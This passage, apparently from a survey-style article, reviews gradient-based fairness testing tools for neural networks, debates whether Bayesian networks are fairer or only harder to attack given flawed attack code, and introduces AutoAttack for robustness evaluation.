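5. Starting from each pair, make 1,000 small changes, each moving one randomly chosen feature up or down by one unit. Choose features with small gradients more often, and keep every new pair with different decisions.

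Lines 2 to 4 are the global phase, which pushes a pair towards the decision boundary. Line 5 is the local phase, which looks for more pairs nearby.

Suppose the loan model also uses sex, so that its score is z = 3x₁ − x₂ + 0.4s, where s is 0 for men and 1 for women. An applicant with features (0.5, 0.5) scores 1.0 as a man and 1.4 as a woman, so the model approves both. If "approve" is the correct label, both gradients point toward lower x₁ and higher x₂. Each step changes both features by one unit, 0.1, and lowers both scores by 0.4. After three steps the features are (0.2, 0.8) and the scores are −0.2 and 0.2, so the model rejects the man and approves the woman.

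With steps of 0.2, the scores would jump from 0.2 and 0.6 to −0.6 and −0.2. Both versions would cross the boundary in the same step, so ADF would miss the pair. Zhang and colleagues warn that overly large steps can have this effect.

In the local phase, ADF would choose x₂ three times as often as x₁, because the gradient for x₂ is a third as large. This preference is right here because, from (0.2, 0.8), moving x₂ by 0.1 in either direction keeps the decisions different, but doing the same with x₁ makes them equal.

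Zhang and colleagues tested six-layer networks on census, bank marketing and German credit data. They compared ADF with AEQUITAS, an older tool that searches mostly at random, and then retrained the networks with some of the pairs added to the training data.

| Data and protected attribute | Pairs found by AEQUITAS | Pairs found by ADF | Random inputs with unequal decisions | The same after retraining on ADF's pairs |
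|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, age | 6,045 | 256,980 | 10.88% | 2.26% |
| Census, race | 4,737 | 139,179 | 9.75% | 6.15% |
| Census, gender | 2,930 | 47,644 | 3.14% | 1.65% |
| Bank, age | 8,949 | 364,758 | 4.60% | 1.19% |
| Credit, age | 38,479 | 233,664 | 27.93% | 12.05% |
| Credit, gender | 4,996 | 73,497 | 7.68% | 3.93% |

ADF took between one and two minutes to find 1,000 pairs. In the census test for gender, 18% of the distinct records it generated had unequal decisions, about six times the 3.14% rate among random records. ADF searches mainly where it has already found unequal treatment, so the 18% doesn't estimate the share of people the network treats unequally.

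An auditor who only wants to know whether this network ever treats men and women differently hardly needs a gradient, since about 23 of 738 random inputs would reveal a difference. Zhang and colleagues want many pairs for retraining, but the benefit of extra pairs seems to shrink quickly. ADF found about 25 times as many pairs as AEQUITAS, but retraining on them reduced the share of random inputs with unequal decisions by 57.2% on average, compared with 45.1% for AEQUITAS's pairs.

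### Four later tools

*Efficient white-box fairness testing through gradient search* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2021) presents EIDIG, a tool that keeps the two phases but makes them faster. EIDIG follows the gradient of the model's output instead of the loss, which shortens the calculation. The global phase adds a share of earlier gradients to the current one (momentum), which can carry the search past a local peak. The local phase reuses gradient information for several steps before recomputing it. EIDIG found 19.11% more pairs than the best earlier method, with a speedup of 121.49%, and retraining on its pairs reduced discrimination by 80.03%.

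Using the output's gradient does not solve saturation. When the correct answer has a probability of 0.999, the probability and the loss have about equally small derivatives with respect to z. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) lists vanishing gradients and local optima as weaknesses of both ADF and EIDIG.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *NeuronFair*, try to reduce this problem by starting backpropagation from a hidden layer. They feed the network pairs of records that differ only in the protected attribute and measure how much each neuron's output changes. In the layer that reacts most strongly, they call the neurons that change most "biased neurons". They then search for records that increase the differences in those neurons. Because the gradient passes through fewer layers on its way to the input, it is less likely to vanish.

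For gender in the census data, NeuronFair found 122,370 pairs, compared with 57,386 for EIDIG and 33,365 for ADF. It took 122 seconds per 1,000 pairs, while EIDIG took 156 and ADF 298. On the Compas data, though, it found slightly fewer pairs than EIDIG or ADF. The tools again differed less in the effect of retraining than in the number of pairs they found. Averaged over all datasets, retraining reduced unequal decisions by 87.24% with NeuronFair's pairs, 83.30% with ADF's and 81.18% with AEQUITAS's.

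Zheng and colleagues also test face detectors, where no input feature records a person's gender. They train a second classifier to predict gender, then use FGSM to alter a photograph until the predicted gender changes. But the altered photograph is an adversarial example for the gender classifier, and the face may look exactly the same to a human. If the detector then finds a face in only one of the two photographs, the reason may be a general sensitivity to small changes, unrelated to gender.

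Monjezi, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks*, rank cases by severity. Their tool, DICE, runs the model on a person's data with every combination of protected attributes, then groups the resulting scores so that no two scores in a group differ by more than 0.025. The severity is log₂ k bits, where k is the number of groups. With 16 combinations of sex, race and age, the severity is 0 bits if all the scores fall into one group and 4 bits if each score forms its own group. DICE's global phase uses gradients to try to split the largest group.

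In an hour on the census data, DICE generated about 230,000 test cases. Only about six reached the highest severity, and a developer could examine those first. DICE also identified a neuron whose removal reduced the average number of groups by about 20% and accuracy by three percentage points. In 15-minute searches for unequal treatment by sex, DICE found 79,000 pairs, NeuronFair found 21,600 and ADF found 18,200.

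The number of bits depends on how many different scores the protected attributes can produce, not on how far apart those scores are. Scores of 0.1 and 0.9 form two groups, or 1 bit. Scores of 0.50, 0.53, 0.56, 0.59 and 0.62 form five groups, or 2.3 bits, though the largest difference is 0.12. DICE uses the distance between groups only to break ties.

All these tools need the network's weights. *MAFT* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adapts EIDIG to use only the model's scores. It estimates the gradient for each feature by raising that feature by h and dividing the change in the score by h. With n features, this takes n + 1 inputs, which the model can process in batches.

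Wang and colleagues recommend setting h to 1, which is one unit of a coded feature. The estimate is then the exact effect of a one-unit increase, which suits a search that moves one unit at a time. With h at 0.000001 or below, MAFT did worse than ADF because the changes were too small to give a useful estimate. Across 14 tests on seven datasets, MAFT found 5.58% more pairs than EIDIG and was 15.91% slower, but neither difference was statistically significant. An outside auditor can run this type of search without seeing the weights. Wang and colleagues did not retrain any networks on MAFT's pairs.

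### What does a count of pairs measure?

The number of pairs found depends heavily on the search, so it is not a reliable measure of unfairness. In the census test for gender, ADF found its 47,644 pairs from only 334 successful seeds, or about 143 pairs per seed, and many of these records must be nearly identical. More local attempts would have raised the total without making the network any less fair.

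In *Dissecting Global Search*, Quan, Li and colleagues (2025) kept the total at 100,000 local attempts and changed only how they divided them among starting pairs. ADF found 17,694 pairs with 1,000 attempts from each of 100 starting pairs, and 27,525 with 200 attempts from each of 500.

Their own tool, GRFT, puts more effort into finding starting pairs and doesn't use gradients. A genetic algorithm repeatedly combines and alters records, favouring those whose scores depend most on the protected attributes. A random search then looks for more pairs nearby. On ordinarily trained networks, GRFT found an average of 358,843 pairs in 68 seconds, while EIDIG found 145,420 in just over three hours. GRFT is faster partly because it processes many records at once, which is harder for the gradient-based tools. On the bank data, however, EIDIG found more pairs than GRFT, 257,761 compared with 138,389.

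Gradients still made each local attempt more productive. When Quan and colleagues replaced GRFT's random local search with EIDIG's, the count rose from 13,079 to 23,039 for the same number of attempts, but the search took 706 seconds instead of 1.8.

The choice of tool matters more after someone has tried to repair a network. One simple repair adds copies of the training records with the protected attribute changed and the label left alone. On census networks repaired this way, ADF found an average of 534 pairs and GRFT found 7,284. On Compas, ADF found 9 and GRFT 241. An auditor who relied on ADF would have greatly underestimated the remaining unfairness. Quan and colleagues suggest that fairer networks have smoother gradients, which are less useful for guiding a search, so the repair may also make the test less effective.

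Retraining on discovered pairs had mixed results in their experiments. Retraining on pairs from EIDIG cut the number that GRFT could find on the census data by about 81%, but raised it from 372 to 928 on Compas. A count of zero can be misleading. On the credit and Compas data, no tool found any pairs in networks repaired by a third method, because those networks gave every input the same answer.

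One response is to measure the variety of the pairs as well as their number. Zheng and colleagues calculate what share of ADF's pairs lie close to one of NeuronFair's, and what share of NeuronFair's lie close to one of ADF's. NeuronFair covered a larger share of ADF's pairs than ADF did of NeuronFair's under every definition of "close" they used, though the gap shrank as the definition became looser. This comparison shows which tool searched more widely, but not how much both missed.

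As with Fair-FGSM, the people in the pairs may be unrealistic. In an example from the census data, Zhang and colleagues start with a record whose native-country code is 100, which means the value is missing. ADF's step, followed by clipping, changes the code to 39, which stands for an actual country. Country codes have no natural order, so even a move from 38 to 39 can't be treated as a small change.

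The problem can be worse with text. Zhang and colleagues also tested classifiers that label online comments as toxic or harmless. They replaced ordinary words with synonyms to find pairs of comments that differ only in a sensitive word. In one test for ethnic bias, the program treated "Jews" as an ordinary word and replaced it with "Gypsies", from a list of ten supposed synonyms that also included "Nazis" and "Catholics". The new comment is about different people, so it does not show how the classifier treats the original one.

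Monjezi and colleagues acknowledge that changing protected attributes can create impossible people, and suggest adding rules, such as a minimum age for being married. *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) notes that white-box tools often fail to produce natural examples. *Latent Imitator* (2023) addresses this with a generator trained to produce realistic records. Its method, LIMI, moves the generator's input to an approximate decision boundary and tests the resulting records. The paper reports a 19.65% improvement in naturalness and 9.42 times as many pairs as competing methods.

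Quan and colleagues could not reproduce that numerical advantage over ADF on ordinary networks, where LIMI found 11,849 pairs on average and ADF found 140,958. LIMI did find more pairs on networks repaired with flipped attributes, 1,425 to ADF's 979. Even where LIMI finds fewer pairs, its results may be more useful to an auditor if they are more believable.

Some recent work moves away from using gradients or counting discovered pairs. The 2025 paper on concolic testing presents PyFair, which uses a solver to explore the network's possible paths more systematically. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) aims for a repair with a deterministic guarantee, which discovering more pairs could not provide.

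### Attacking a whole population

*Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, by Yurochkin and colleagues, presents SenSR, a method that attacks all the training records together. It uses the kind of fairness metric described earlier, which ignores movement along learned sensitive directions. The attacker can move every record but can't change the labels, and the average squared fairness distance must stay within a set limit. Training tries to minimise the highest average loss that such an attacker can cause.

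Because the budget applies to the average, the attacker can move one person a long way and leave others where they are. To handle this, SenSR puts a price λ on distance. For each person x with label y, it searches for the x* that maximises

J(θ, x*, y) − λ · d_fair(x, x*)².

SenSR takes repeated gradient steps, much like PGD, but uses a penalty on movement, weighted by λ, instead of a projection. It raises λ when the average move is over budget and lowers it when the average is under.

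In this example, x₂ in the original loan model, z = 3x₁ − x₂, is a neighbourhood score that reveals ethnicity. The attack can change x₂ without penalty, but λ is so high that x₁ barely moves. Both features must stay between 0 and 1. For the applicant (0.2, 0.4) with the label "approve", the attack raises x₂ to 1, and the approval probability falls from 0.55 to 0.40. Training on the attacked record moves the weight on x₂ from −1 towards zero.

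For an applicant with the same features but the label "reject", the attack lowers x₂ to 0. The gradient for a weight is proportional to its input, so training on this record does not change the weight on x₂. Over many applicants, the model stops using the neighbourhood score. If the weight became positive, both attacks would change direction and training would push it back down.

In *Statistical Inference for Individual Fairness*, Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021) audit a trained model with an attack similar to the one SenSR uses in training. They draw a random sample of people and move each person's data along the gradient of SenSR's penalised loss for a fixed time. They then divide each person's loss after the attack by their loss before it. An average ratio of 1 means the attack did not raise the loss, and a high ratio means the model performs much worse for people similar to those in the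 sample.

The auditor chooses a tolerable average ratio, such as 1.25, and calculates a lower confidence limit for the model's average ratio. Suppose 100 people have an average ratio of 1.40 with a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard error is 0.08, so the one-sided 95% lower limit is 1.40 − 1.645 × 0.08 = 1.27, and the auditor can conclude that the model exceeds the tolerance. With 50 people and the same average and standard deviation, the lower limit would be 1.21, which is below 1.25, so the auditor could not draw that conclusion.

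This interval, like the sampling bound that Doherty and colleagues use, does not account for the possibility that the attack failed. If every gradient is zero, every ratio is exactly 1 and the interval shrinks to a single point, which would look like extremely precise evidence of fairness.

A loss ratio can also rank cases differently from a score difference. If the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.99 to 0.97, the loss triples. If it falls from 0.55 to 0.45, the loss rises by only about a third, although the score difference is five times as large and the decision changes. A model that is very accurate for most people could therefore fail this audit because of tiny score differences.

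RIFair searches for a change that, when applied equally to a person and to similar people, makes the model wrong or makes it treat them differently. In the example of the loan model that uses sex, the man and woman with features (0.5, 0.5) should both get the loan. If x₁ falls by 0.3 and x₂ rises by 0.3 for both, the woman still gets the loan but the man doesn't. A robustness test that attacked only the woman's record would count the model's answer as correct. If both features move by 0.4 instead, the model wrongly rejects both applicants, and a search for unequal pairs would miss this because the two are treated equally.

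The table compares what these methods need and what an auditor can do with their results.

| Method | What it searches for | Access needed | What its output can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADF and EIDIG | Many pairs that differ only in a protected attribute and get different decisions | Weights | Proof of unequal decisions for those records, and data for retraining |
| NeuronFair | The same pairs, guided by neurons that react to the attribute | Weights and hidden-layer outputs | The same, plus a clue to where in the network the attribute matters |
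| DICE | People whose scores vary most across protected attributes | Weights | A ranking of cases by severity |
| MAFT | The same pairs as EIDIG | Scores | The same proof for a model whose weights are secret |
| SenSR | Shifts in the training population that raise the average loss | Weights, labels and control of training | A model trained to resist the shifts found, without a guarantee against others |
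| Test by Maity and colleagues | Moves to similar people that raise the loss | Gradients, labels and a random sample | Statistical evidence that the average loss ratio is too high |
| RIFair | Shared changes that cause wrong or unequal answers | At least the model's answers, and labels | Examples of failures that a test of accuracy or fairness alone could miss |

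## Are Bayesian networks fairer, or only harder to attack?

Doherty and colleagues developed Fair-FGSM and Fair-PGD to compare Bayesian neural networks with ordinary ones. The attacks produced smaller score differences in the Bayesian networks. Either these networks treat similar people more alike, or the attacks work less well on them. The second possibility is serious because researchers had earlier reported that Bayesian image classifiers resist gradient attacks, but most of that resistance vanished once another group corrected the attack code.

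### Predicting with many sampled networks

Ordinary training produces one set of weights, while Bayesian training produces a probability distribution over weights, called the posterior. The posterior combines a prior, a broad distribution chosen before seeing the data, with a measure of how well each set of weights fits the data. To score an applicant, the model draws, say, 50 sets of weights from the posterior, runs the network with each set and averages the scores.

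Suppose three draws for the loan model give the weights (3, −1), (2, −2) and (4, 0). For the applicant (0.2, 0.4), the approval probabilities are 0.55, 0.40 and 0.69, and the Bayesian model outputs their average, 0.55. Averaging the probabilities rather than the values of z affects how an attacker should proceed.

Nobody can calculate the exact posterior of a realistic network. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples that would follow it exactly if the procedure ran for long enough, but it is too slow for networks with more than a few hundred thousand weights. Variational inference (VI) needs less computation. It fits a simple distribution, often a Gaussian, to the posterior and samples from that instead.

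### The fairness experiments

Doherty and colleagues trained ordinary, HMC and VI networks of various depths and widths on Adult and on Folktables, a newer collection of US census data, with gender as the sensitive attribute. They ran Fair-FGSM with a weighted norm and Fair-PGD with a Mahalanobis distance on each dataset, both at ε = 0.1. They compared the largest score difference each attack found.

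HMC networks had lower values than ordinary networks of the same size in the vast majority of cases. VI networks generally did too, except on Adult under Fair-PGD with the Mahalanobis distance. On Adult, Bayesian networks with three layers of 16 or 32 neurons also had lower values than ordinary ones at other settings of ε.

Doherty and colleagues ran a second experiment to find the reason. They attacked 100 random test records using between 1 and 50 sampled networks, and repeated each draw 15 times. Going from 1 to 50 networks cut the measured bias by about half, most clearly for HMC. For comparison, they also averaged ordinary networks trained separately, known as a deep ensemble, but adding more networks made almost no difference. Even a single network sampled from the Bayesian posterior looked significantly fairer than the ensemble.

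They suggest that Bayesian training and averaging both contribute, possibly by making the gradients smaller. But smaller gradients can mean either that the score really changes less or that the attack has less to follow.

### Why averaged gradients can vanish

The idea that averaging shrinks gradients comes from *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020). Its main theorem is that, in an idealised limit, the loss gradient averaged over the posterior is zero at almost every realistic input. The fairness paper shares three of its four authors with this earlier paper.

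The argument treats realistic inputs as a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible inputs. Most combinations of pixel values look like noise, so digit images fill very little of the space. It then has two steps:

1. With unlimited data and a large enough network, every sampled network fits the data perfectly. Its loss is therefore zero everywhere on the surface, and the gradient can only point away from the surface.
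2. The data do not determine what a network does off the surface. For any network whose loss gradient points one way, another network fits the data equally well and has the opposite gradient. If the prior favours neither, the two gradients cancel in the average.

The theorem assumes a smooth surface, an uninformative prior, full training and samples from the exact posterior. Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that real networks never reach the limit and that they have no rigorous way to tell how close a network is to it.

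The second step also requires the two kinds of network to have equal total probability, not just that an opposite network exists. In the follow-up *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) describe the cancellation in the 2020 paper as a conjecture. They prove it for infinitely wide networks when the surface is a flat linear subspace, and expect it to hold approximately for some curved surfaces. Their result applies only to the average, so each sampled network can still be vulnerable.

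They also measured the effect in a regression problem with two input features, where all the data lie on the line x₁ = x₂. With 512 hidden neurons, the average slope at right angles to the line was 0.013 for an HMC network and 0.123 for an ordinary one. The slopes along the line were much closer, at 1.20 and 1.53. In regression, the average of the sampled networks' slopes equals the slope of their averaged prediction. The small gradient therefore came from a Bayesian prediction that was flatter near the data, not from a fault in the attack.

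### The corrected attacks

Carbone and colleagues tested the theorem's practical value on 500 images from each of two collections, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). At ε = 0.1, their MNIST network trained with HMC kept 97.0% accuracy under PGD, but accuracy fell to 85.0% when they moved each pixel up or down by 0.1 at random. Random changes also lowered accuracy more than both gradient attacks on the two Fashion-MNIST networks. Carbone and colleagues took this to confirm that vanishing gradients make the attacks ineffective. It also shows that the attacks missed adversarial examples, which is one of the warning signs Athalye and colleagues list.

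Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the published code, corrected it and attacked the MNIST networks again.

| Bayesian method | Attack | Accuracy originally reported | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | FGSM | 96.0% | 11.62% |
| HMC | PGD | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| VI | FGSM | 93.6% | 51.45% |
| VI | PGD | 93.8% | 0.07% |

They found three problems in the code.

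**Double softmax.** Softmax turns a network's logits into probabilities. Standard attack software expects logits and applies softmax itself, but a Bayesian network outputs probabilities, so the software applies softmax a second time. With ten digit classes, this turns a probability of 100% into 23% and a probability of 0% into about 9%. The loss then differs little between a confident correct answer and a confident mistake, which weakens the attack.

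**Overflow.** The networks' logits were so large that the computed gradient was exactly zero for many images, as with the ballot classifiers. Feng and colleagues rescaled the logits by a factor of 100 while searching for adversarial examples, then tested the examples on the original network.

The code averaged the loss gradients of the sampled networks, when it should have calculated the gradient of the loss for their averaged prediction.

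The table does not isolate the effect of these corrections. The 2020 paper gives ε = 0.1 and 15 PGD steps, while Feng and colleagues used ε = 0.3 and 40 steps. Part of the drop may come from the larger ε.

Feng and colleagues also trained their own networks with four Bayesian methods, including HMC and VI. Under PGD at ε = 0.3, the Bayesian convolutional networks were between 0.52% and 0.64% accurate on MNIST, and an ordinary one was 1.10% accurate. Almost any undefended network fails at that limit, so this comparison could easily miss a modest advantage. They therefore repeated the test at smaller limits with a range of training settings. Robust accuracy varied a lot with the settings, but the Bayesian networks had no marked advantage.

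A revised version of the paper by Bortolussi and colleagues still reports that Bayesian networks withstand attack better than an ordinary network. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, PGD left 86.4% accuracy for HMC, 50.8% for VI and 33.4% for an ordinary network, although the HMC network was also less accurate on clean images (91.4%, compared with 98.4%). The attack formula in that paper still averages the loss gradients. Bortolussi and colleagues found a similar ranking with ZOO, an attack that estimates slopes from the model's outputs instead of using its internal gradients. That is better evidence, but ZOO can also stall where the averaged prediction is flat.

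None of this refutes the theorem, and Feng and colleagues say they do not dispute it. The theorem shows only that a particular gradient vanishes in the limit, so the network may still have adversarial examples, and a finite network may be far from the limit.

### Average of the losses or loss of the average

An attack on a model that averages the predictions of its sampled networks should try to make the averaged prediction wrong. Averaging the loss gradients instead targets the average loss of the individual networks.

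The difference matters most when one sampled network is confidently wrong. If a network gives the correct answer probability p, the slope of its loss is proportional to 1 − p, and the slope of the probability itself is proportional to p(1 − p). When the network is confidently wrong, p is close to 0, so the first factor is close to 1 and the second is close to 0. The network therefore dominates the averaged loss gradient, even though a small change to the input barely changes its contribution to the averaged score.

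Consider an example with three sampled networks and one feature x, which the attacker can move from 0 by up to 0.3. Two networks have the logit 3 + 10x for the correct answer, and the third has −5 − 10x.

| x | Score from each of the first two | Score from the third | Averaged score | Average of the losses | Loss of the averaged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.953 | 0.007 | 0.637 | 1.70 | 0.45 |
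| 0.3 | 0.998 | 0.0003 | 0.665 | 2.67 | 0.41 |
| −0.3 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.373 | 1.17 | 0.99 |

At x = 0, the averaged loss gradient is positive because of the third network, so the attack moves x up to 0.3. This raises the average loss but makes the model more confident in the correct answer. An attack on the averaged score moves x down to −0.3 and flips the answer. Taking more steps would not help the first attack, because its gradient would keep moving x up.

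An attack is still stronger when it averages gradients over several random networks than when it uses the gradient of one at each step. Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, re-tested Adv-BNN, a defence that combines Bayesian networks with adversarial training. On a collection of photographs at ε = 0.07, PGD with one sampled gradient per step left 21.1% accuracy, and PGD with averaged gradients left 8.6%. An ordinary adversarially trained network, whose training settings Zimmermann had improved, kept 10.8%, so the Bayesian advantage had come from the weak attack.

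The right attack objective depends on how the model uses its random draws. Averaging the losses across draws makes sense when the model predicts from a single draw. For a model that averages many draws, Feng and colleagues recommend attacking the loss of the averaged output.

### When both gradients vanish

Even the correct objective can have a zero gradient. Suppose two sampled networks have logits 2 + 30x and 2 − 30x. At x = 0, both give the correct answer a probability of 0.88, and their slopes are equal and opposite, so the average of the loss gradients and the gradient of the averaged score are both zero.

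At x = 0.1, the networks' logits are 5 and −1, which give scores of 0.993 and 0.269 and an average of 0.63. The average score is 0.25 lower than at x = 0, and by symmetry it falls by the same amount at x = −0.1. FGSM detects no difference because it starts at x = 0, where the slope of the average score is zero.

Averaging does make the model more stable, since either network alone can change by 0.61 within this limit. But the averaged model also has a weakness that FGSM misses, so an auditor who relied on FGSM would greatly overestimate how much averaging helps.

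A random start solves this particular problem. At x = 0.01, the averaged score slopes downwards, and repeated steps lead to x = 0.1. In practice, the gradients of a finite number of sampled networks rarely cancel exactly, and Carbone and colleagues point out that even a tiny remainder can guide FGSM if its sign is meaningful. But if the sign mostly depends on which networks were sampled, FGSM amounts to adding random noise.

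### How much of the fairness result survives?

The published formula for Fair-FGSM averages the loss gradients of the sampled networks, which is the weaker of the two objectives. If the code does the same, the attack could miss differences in Bayesian models that it would find in ordinary ones. This risk grows with the number of sampled networks, so it could explain some of the fall in measured bias as that number goes from 1 to 50.

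It need not explain all of it, because averaging can genuinely reduce unfairness and can never make it worse than the members' average. Let fᵢ be the sampled networks and δ*ᵢ the true largest difference for each one. For any two similar people x′ and x″,

|average of fᵢ(x′) − average of fᵢ(x″)| ≤ average of |fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x″)| ≤ average of δ*ᵢ.

The averaged model's δ* is therefore at most the average of its members' values. It is below that average when the networks react differently to the same change, or have their worst cases at different pairs of people. By the same reasoning, adding random draws can't increase the expected δ*. The direction of the trend that Doherty and colleagues found is therefore believable, but its size depends on an attack that may weaken as draws are added.

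The result for single sampled networks is stronger evidence of a real effect. These networks already looked fairer than the deep ensemble, even though with one network there are no other gradients to cancel and the average of the losses equals the loss of the average.

Overflow could still affect a single network if its logits were as large as those in the image experiments. A double softmax is less of a concern because the census tasks have only two possible answers. With two answers, the second softmax turns a probability p into 1/(1 + e^(1 − 2p)), which rises with p. For a single network, the gradient therefore keeps its sign, and FGSM takes the same step unless rounding interferes.

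Nobody has shown that the fairness code contains any of these errors. Feng and colleagues examined code for image classifiers, not for the fairness experiments. They did find a double softmax and averaged gradients in the code for a 2021 method of training certifiably robust Bayesian networks, and they say these errors raised an HMC network's measured accuracy under attack from about 6% to 40%. Wicker, Laurenti and Patane co-wrote both the 2021 paper and the fairness paper, so there is good reason to check the fairness code too.

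If vanishing gradients were the main explanation, wider networks would probably look fairer, since the theorem applies to very wide networks and wider HMC networks looked more robust in the image experiments. Doherty and colleagues found that wider networks were less fair, which also counts slightly against that explanation. But they describe this trend for all their networks together, so it may not hold for the Bayesian ones separately.

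A lower δ can also be real without changing any decisions. Halving every weight in the toy loan model would leave every decision unchanged but lower δ* from 0.10 to 0.05, because all the scores would move closer to 0.5. Averaging networks that disagree also pulls scores towards 0.5. Such a model is fairer by the ε-δ definition, but this matters little to applicants if the lender only uses the yes-or-no answer. The comparison by Doherty and colleagues covers only δ, so it can't show whether the Bayesian networks were fairer simply because their scores were less decisive.

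Bayesian networks are plausibly somewhat fairer on these two datasets, but the evidence does not show that they are twice as fair or that the advantage would hold under a stronger attack.

### Tests that could decide

The easiest test would be to attack the same trained networks again, using the gradient of the averaged score. The attacker would search for both higher and lower scores, start from several random points and record how often the gradient is zero. If the Bayesian networks' values rose to match those of ordinary networks, the apparent advantage would have come from the attack, whereas if the gap remained, a weak objective could not explain it.

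A search without gradients would be a useful check. The auditor could change each person's sex directly, then try many small changes to the other features and compare the averaged scores. Feng and colleagues also suggest attacking a few fixed samples from the posterior when the full model appears robust. The auditor could then test any pair of people found that way on the averaged model, which could reveal a difference that cancelling gradients had hidden.

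Proving that a Bayesian model is fairer requires an upper bound on its δ*. Each sampled network is an ordinary network, so the mixed-integer method of Benussi and colleagues could certify an upper bound on its δ*. By the inequality above, the average of 50 such bounds is a valid bound for the model that averages those 50 networks. If this average were lower than a difference found in an ordinary network, the Bayesian model would have a lower δ* than that network. At three minutes per network, the calculation would take two and a half hours.

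This bound ignores cancellation between the networks, so it could be too loose to settle the question. In the example with logits 2 + 30x and 2 − 30x, the bound is at least 0.61, although the averaged score changes by only 0.25 around x = 0. A certifier that handles all 50 networks together could give a tighter bound, but it would have to solve a much larger problem.

No published study appears to have run these tests on the fairness of Bayesian networks. Certification research has mostly dealt with their robustness. *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods that bound a Bayesian network's expected output over a set of inputs. If that set contained everyone similar to one person, the bound would give a limit on how much the expected output could vary among them.

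Their own method, RAC-BNN, samples both inputs and weights and draws a boundary around the resulting outputs. For a single score, 949 samples are enough to say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of outputs fall outside the boundary. RAC-BNN also bounds the average of the worst outputs, such as the worst 25%. These guarantees cover rare cases better than an ordinary average does, but they can't certify δ* because they still allow a small share of outputs to be worse.

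The closest follow-up on fairness is the dissertation by Stephens Kehoe, who trained 3,000 Bayesian networks on the Adult data. Half were trained with a method that uses Fair-FGSM to generate a similar person for each training record. This method improved measured fairness and slightly reduced accuracy. But the study compares Bayesian networks only with each other, and it uses the same one-step attack for training and for measuring fairness. The networks may therefore have learned to defeat the attack without becoming fairer, much as image networks trained with FGSM learned to resist that attack but not stronger ones.

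## What a failed attack supports

If an attack finds no violation, the claim that there is none rests on three premises:

1. The attack searched the right set of inputs.
2. It optimised the right quantity.
3. It would probably have found a violation if there had been one.

Even when all three hold, the strength of the conclusion depends on how common violations are. Suppose half of all networks of a certain kind have a violation, and the attack finds it in 95% of those. When the attack fails on a new network, the probability of a violation drops from 50% to about 5%. If the attack found only 20% of violations, the probability would drop only to 44%. If nine in ten networks have a violation, which is a reasonable guess for a new and untested defence, the probability is still 31% after the stronger attack fails.

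### How the premises fail

If the set is too large, the attack reports violations that don't count, as Fair-FGSM can if its step is not scaled back. An auditor can catch these by measuring every reported change. If the set is too small, the attack misses real violations, as Fair-FGSM can when clipping keeps it from comparing a man with a woman. To catch this, the auditor has to list the inputs the claim covers and confirm that the attack can reach them.

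The second premise concerns the loss that the attack maximises. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) calls a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. Several evaluations examined in the paper used inconsistent losses, so those attacks could have failed even with a perfect optimiser. Fair-FGSM's loss is also inconsistent when an auditor uses it to test ε-δ fairness, because a large score difference in the wrong direction lowers the loss.

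Even the choice of label can make an attack's objective inconsistent. Kurakin and colleagues recommended attacking the predicted label to avoid label leaking. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* describes an evaluation that also did this for images the network had already misclassified. Pushing such an image away from the predicted label sometimes corrected the mistake, which made the network look more robust than it was.

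The third premise is the hardest to check because nobody has a list of a real network's violations to compare with what the attack found. Gradient masking, a poor step size or too few restarts can make an attack miss violations even when its set and objective are right.

### AutoAttack

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) built AutoAttack to remove the choices that evaluators often get wrong. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. The resulting accuracy can be lower than under any single attack. If two attacks each fool the network on 40 of 100 images, accuracy is 60% under each attack alone, but only 20% under both if they succeed on different images.

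Two of the four attacks are versions of APGD, which starts with steps of 2ε and adds some momentum from the previous step. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57 and 70, and more often after that. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the objective, or if the best value has not improved since then and the step size did not change at that check. After halving, it returns to the best point so far. In the earlier example, PGD alternated between two points on either side of a peak and stopped raising the loss. APGD would shorten the steps and get closer to the peak.

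One version of APGD uses the ordinary loss. The other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which rescaling the network's outputs does not affect. For a correctly classified image, the basic DLR loss is

−(highest logit − second highest) / (highest logit − third highest).

With logits of 50, 20 and 10, the DLR loss is −30/40 = −0.75. Multiplying all the logits by ten doesn't change this value, but under the ordinary loss it would saturate the network and make the gradient vanish. AutoAttack uses a variant of DLR that targets nine wrong labels in turn.

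DLR needs at least three labels, so it cannot be used unchanged for a yes-or-no decision such as whether to approve a loan. A natural substitute is the difference between the two logits, which Mahmood and colleagues used on ballot papers.

The other two attacks are FAB, which looks for the nearest part of the decision boundary, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. The table shows five networks' accuracy under each attack. The first four networks are for CIFAR-10 and the last is for MNIST.

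| Training or defence | Originally reported | APGD, ordinary loss | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training by Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Control of neural level sets | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
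| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Training for certification | 96.38% | 95.32% | 94.88% | 96.84% | 93.97% | 93.96% |

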